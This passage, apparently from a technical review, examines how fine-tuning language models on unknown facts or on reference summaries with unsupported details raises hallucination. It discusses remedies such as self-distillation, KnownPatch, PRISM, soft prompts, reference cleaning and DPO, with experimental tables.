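| Unknown | Never right, and no random sample is either | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

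The "unknown" label seems reliable. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

### The effect of learning new facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, then tested it on questions that weren't in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest.

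Test accuracy changed roughly linearly with the number of unknown and known facts the model learned. Learning enough unknown facts to make up 10% of the training set lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while learning the same number of known facts raised it by about 0.7. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data, but by less than half as much.

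The damage was greatest when all the training facts came from one of the less familiar groups. The table lists accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

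After 50 training passes through unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had once answered reliably. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of this loss. The best training facts were those the model already recalled, but unreliably, perhaps because they gave it practice in recalling such facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". With an even mix of known and unknown facts, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, and accuracy no longer fell with more training. But the model declined 41% of the questions. Out of 100 questions, its wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 and its right answers from 43 to about 36. Warning prompts led to a similar trade-off.

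### Why new facts damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and looked for the cause. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and held back other highly known facts for testing.

In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy stayed stable at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the decline. For two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, final accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower with the new facts than without them.

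Fine-tuning might increase hallucination by teaching the model a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer. The model might also run out of capacity to store facts, or new facts might interfere with old ones that it represents in a similar way.

To compare these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Some had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and others had city-like names with one or two parts replaced by code. The table compares 10,000 new facts of each type. Similarity is the average cosine similarity, before this training, between the model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities.

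| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

After training on a million new facts, the model lost 39 points when the facts used city-like names and at most 4 when they used random codes. If lack of room were the cause, the random codes should have led to a large drop too. The idea that the model learned a habit of guessing also fits poorly, since it had to learn answers it didn't know in every case. That explanation remains possible, though, because a model could learn to guess only about things named with random codes.

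A simple model of memory shows how interference could work. Suppose that the model stores each place as an internal vector $k$ and each possible answer as an output vector $u$. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of answer $y$ for Milan by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

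Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two places are. If it is large, training on Bergadena also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. The model still answers correctly for Milan as long as "Italy" keeps the highest score, so it should lose the facts it holds less firmly first. This is what happened, with accuracy on maybe-known facts falling from about 64% to 43%. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that this account predicts only the order of the effects, not their size.

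### Self-distillation

Their remedy, self-distillation, keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself.

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a copy of this version as the "teacher".
3. Continue training on known and new facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions.

Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss is

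$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\mathrm{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose the teacher gives "Greece" a 10% probability as Bergadena's country. Ordinary SFT keeps pushing the model's probability towards 100%. In the simplified loss, the two terms balance at 55%, halfway between 10% and 100%, so the model answers "Greece" without becoming certain of it.

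With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts dropped only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary SFT. LoRA and several other methods that limit changes to the weights worked much less well, leaving accuracy on held-out facts at 78% to 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

A developer who doesn't need the model to learn new facts can train only its attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. According to the paper's appendix, however, training all the attention weights isn't enough to prevent forgetting. This contradicts the published figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it may refer to the larger models.

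The damage was smaller with more typical training data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on known facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after ordinary SFT and 85.2% after self-distillation. They emphasize a 7.4-point drop from SFT, but they measure it from a peak of 86.9% during training. The drop from the original model was 2.5 points.

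### Adding known facts at the end

A simpler remedy changes only the order of the training data. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call it KnownPatch in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. Before fine-tuning, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people, so they knew exactly which facts were new to the model.

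When all the training questions about birth years concerned unfamiliar people, accuracy on birth years the model already knew fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. Keeping some familiar people in the birth-year questions reduced the damage considerably. The share of new facts within each kind of question may therefore matter more than their share of the whole dataset.

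This happened after three passes through the data, probably before the model had learned most of the new facts. Early stopping may therefore protect a model less well than Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest, at least when every example of one kind is new.

Dang and colleagues found that training on new facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced hallucination. The damage spread mainly through similar wording. After training on new facts in one reasoning task, the model lost about 17 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and about 7 on questions with the same meaning in different words.

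KnownPatch trains the model on new facts first, then on a small number of facts it already knows. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in at random was clearly less effective. Even 5% helped when it came last, and the benefit extended to kinds of facts that weren't included in that 5%. A developer would still need to check that the model remembers the new facts.

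### Softer training on doubtful facts

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps the doubtful facts but trains the model on them less forcefully. The training data pairs real chatbot requests with answers written by the model DeepSeek-V3. *PRISM* marks the words that state facts and gives each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support. A sentence that depends on a riskier one inherits the higher score.

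For marked tokens, PRISM adds the penalty $-\log(1-p)$ to the usual loss, where $p$ is the probability of the target token. Unlikelihood training uses the same penalty to make a model avoid wrong words in summaries. Here, however, ordinary SFT is raising the probability of the same token, so the penalty only softens the training. If a sentence has a risk of 0.5, the penalty has a weight of 0.05 at the recommended setting. The two terms then balance at a probability of $1/1.05$, or about 95%, instead of 100%. (This ignores a difference in how they are averaged.)

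The penalty applies only if the target token is the model's first choice and would stay first after its probability was multiplied by one minus the risk. A token with the maximum risk of 1 would drop to zero probability, so it never receives the penalty, and the method does nothing about the facts with the least support.

PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with ordinary SFT. The gain for Qwen3-4B may be noise. Making the penalty ten times weaker or five times stronger gave a lower average than using no penalty. Xu and colleagues compared PRISM only with other training methods, so it's unclear how it compares with a good prompt.

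Unlike the other experiments on new facts, these tests supplied a source. Two gave the model five retrieved passages with each question, and one used HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector, to check answers against a reference text. The HHEM score rose by only 0.3 to 1.6 points.

### Trained soft prompts

A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors placed before the user's question. The model reads them as if they were words, although they don't correspond to any. If $E$ stands for these vectors, the model's output comes from

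$$p_\theta(y \mid E, q)$$

Training adjusts $E$ and leaves the weights $\theta$ fixed, so the method lies between prompting and fine-tuning. It needs training data and access to the model's internals, but switching it off restores the original model exactly.

Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, trained soft prompts to make models hallucinate less and abstain when unsure. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the prompt was 40 vectors long, and training adjusted about 0.009% as many numbers as the model has weights. For each question with a factual answer $f$ and a hallucinated answer $h$, the loss was

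$$(1-\mu)\,\mathrm{CE}(a) + \mu\,\mathrm{CE}(f) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(h) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

CE is the usual SFT loss for an answer, and $a$ is an abstention such as "I don't know". The weight $\mu$ rises during training, which shifts the emphasis from abstaining to answering. Because of the minus sign, training makes the hallucinated answer less likely, as in gradient ascent. The KL term keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones. A second loss, on 27,000 trivia questions, helps preserve the model's ability to answer.

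The table shows the percentages of hallucinated and correct answers for Gemma. The rest were abstentions. The written instruction was "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer".

| Questions | No prompt | Written instruction | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 58.0, 38.0 | 54.7, 36.0 | 55.0, 39.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.7, 30.9 | 69.6, 23.0 | 65.9, 31.3 |
| WebQuestions | 40.0, 55.0 | 39.7, 54.0 | 37.3, 56.0 |
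| MedHallu (medicine) | 62.0, 29.0 | 66.7, 26.7 | 57.7, 29.7 |
| SimpleQA | 87.2, 9.0 | 85.0, 8.3 | 86.3, 10.3 |

The soft prompt gave the most correct answers in every row, but only slightly more than no prompt. On TruthfulQA, the difference was one question out of 217. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent. Correct answers to the medical questions fell from 22% to 19%, and the model abstained less often on HaluEval than before.

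The comparison with written instructions is also weak. Both models were base versions that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so written instructions were bound to have less effect. Siddiqui and colleagues didn't test any fine-tuned models, so their results show that the method takes fewer resources than fine-tuning but don't show whether it works as well.

### Unsupported details in reference summaries

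Most of these experiments measure how well a model remembers facts. A summarizer should take its facts from the document, so forgetting a few may do little harm. Gekhman and colleagues note that their advice still needs testing on longer texts. The attention effect that Dang and colleagues found could matter more, because a summarizer that attends less to names may mix them up. But they tested it only on questions asked without a source.

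For a summary, the important question is whether a detail is new to the document, not whether it is new to the model. These details might appear in a reference summary of the news item about the Eiffel Tower strike (the last one is invented):

| Detail | In the document? | Known to the model? | What training on it may teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff went on strike on Monday. | Yes | No | To report what the document says |
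| The tower opened in 1889. | No | Yes | To add facts from memory |
| It was the third strike that year. | No | No | To make up details |

A filter that removed facts the model doesn't know would remove the strike, which is the point of the summary, and keep the opening year. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that such filters don't reliably help. They also tested NOVA, which keeps good training examples on subjects familiar to the model. Compared with ordinary SFT, NOVA lowered Llama's HHEM score from 88.1 to 84.1 and barely changed the scores of the two Qwen models.

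Researchers have long suspected that summarization models learn to copy the faults of the summaries they are trained on. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) cites an estimate that 70% of the summaries in XSum contain hallucinations, and warns that fine-tuned models learn to produce similar hallucinations.

The clearest comparison with prompting comes from Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*. They used the same Boston hospital notes and labelling rules as Hegselmann and colleagues, and clinicians counted the hallucinations without knowing which system had written each summary. These are the totals for Llama 3.1 8B:

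| Method | Unsupported or incorrect details | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Prompt, then revise the draft | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Prompt, then revise the errors a detector marked | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| SFT on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| DPO on drafts and their revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

SFT more than doubled the number of unsupported details but left contradictions almost unchanged. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8. This would be expected if the model had learned from the doctors to add details. The clinicians also rated the fine-tuned model's summaries as more fluent and coherent than the prompted ones, so a quick read would have misled readers about which to trust. The prompt asked for one paragraph of key events without medical jargon and did not warn against adding unsupported details.

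DPO had the fewest total hallucinations. Its training pairs came from the model's own drafts and revisions, so it didn't learn from the doctors' additions. Seethakantha and colleagues report DPO only with the detector that worked best, which makes its result look better. They report revision with two detectors: it left 22 hallucinations with the one in the table and 25 with the other. For the smaller Gemma 3 4B, DPO reduced the total only from 15 to 13.

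This experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the researchers didn't also fine-tune on cleaned references. Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on both original and cleaned summaries, which directly tests whether unsupported details in references teach a model to add more. The original summaries averaged 2.86 hallucinations, and the model trained on them averaged a similar 2.60. Training on the cleaned summaries instead cut the model's hallucinations by 40%. Across the 20 test cases, unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medication details from 9 to 1, while contradictions rose from 3 to 4.

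The two experiments make it likely that unsupported details in references cause a model to add more unsupported details. But neither compares SFT on cleaned references with a prompt on the same model, so we don't know which would do better on these notes. SFT on references doesn't always do harm, since in TrueBrief, SFT on reference summaries of news made small models slightly more faithful than a prompt did.

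Cleaning references by hand is slow. The medical students needed 12 to 18 minutes to label each summary. A program can do a rougher job by finding entities, such as names, that appear in the summary but not in the document. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports that deleting sentences with such entities lowered the hallucination rate by 26.8% on CNN news. On XSum, deleting whole examples lowered it by only 3.3%.

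Another option is to give the model more of the source. Hegselmann and colleagues used only one section of each patient's record, but the doctors knew the whole case. Some details that looked unsupported may have been elsewhere in the record. Including those parts would let the model learn to find such details rather than invent them.

Cleaner references would probably reduce hallucination less in the strongest models. In summaries by the more capable models it tested, *HALoGEN* (2025) traced 83% of hallucinations to misreading the document and 17% to adding an outside fact. In both hospital experiments, changing the training data hardly affected contradictions.
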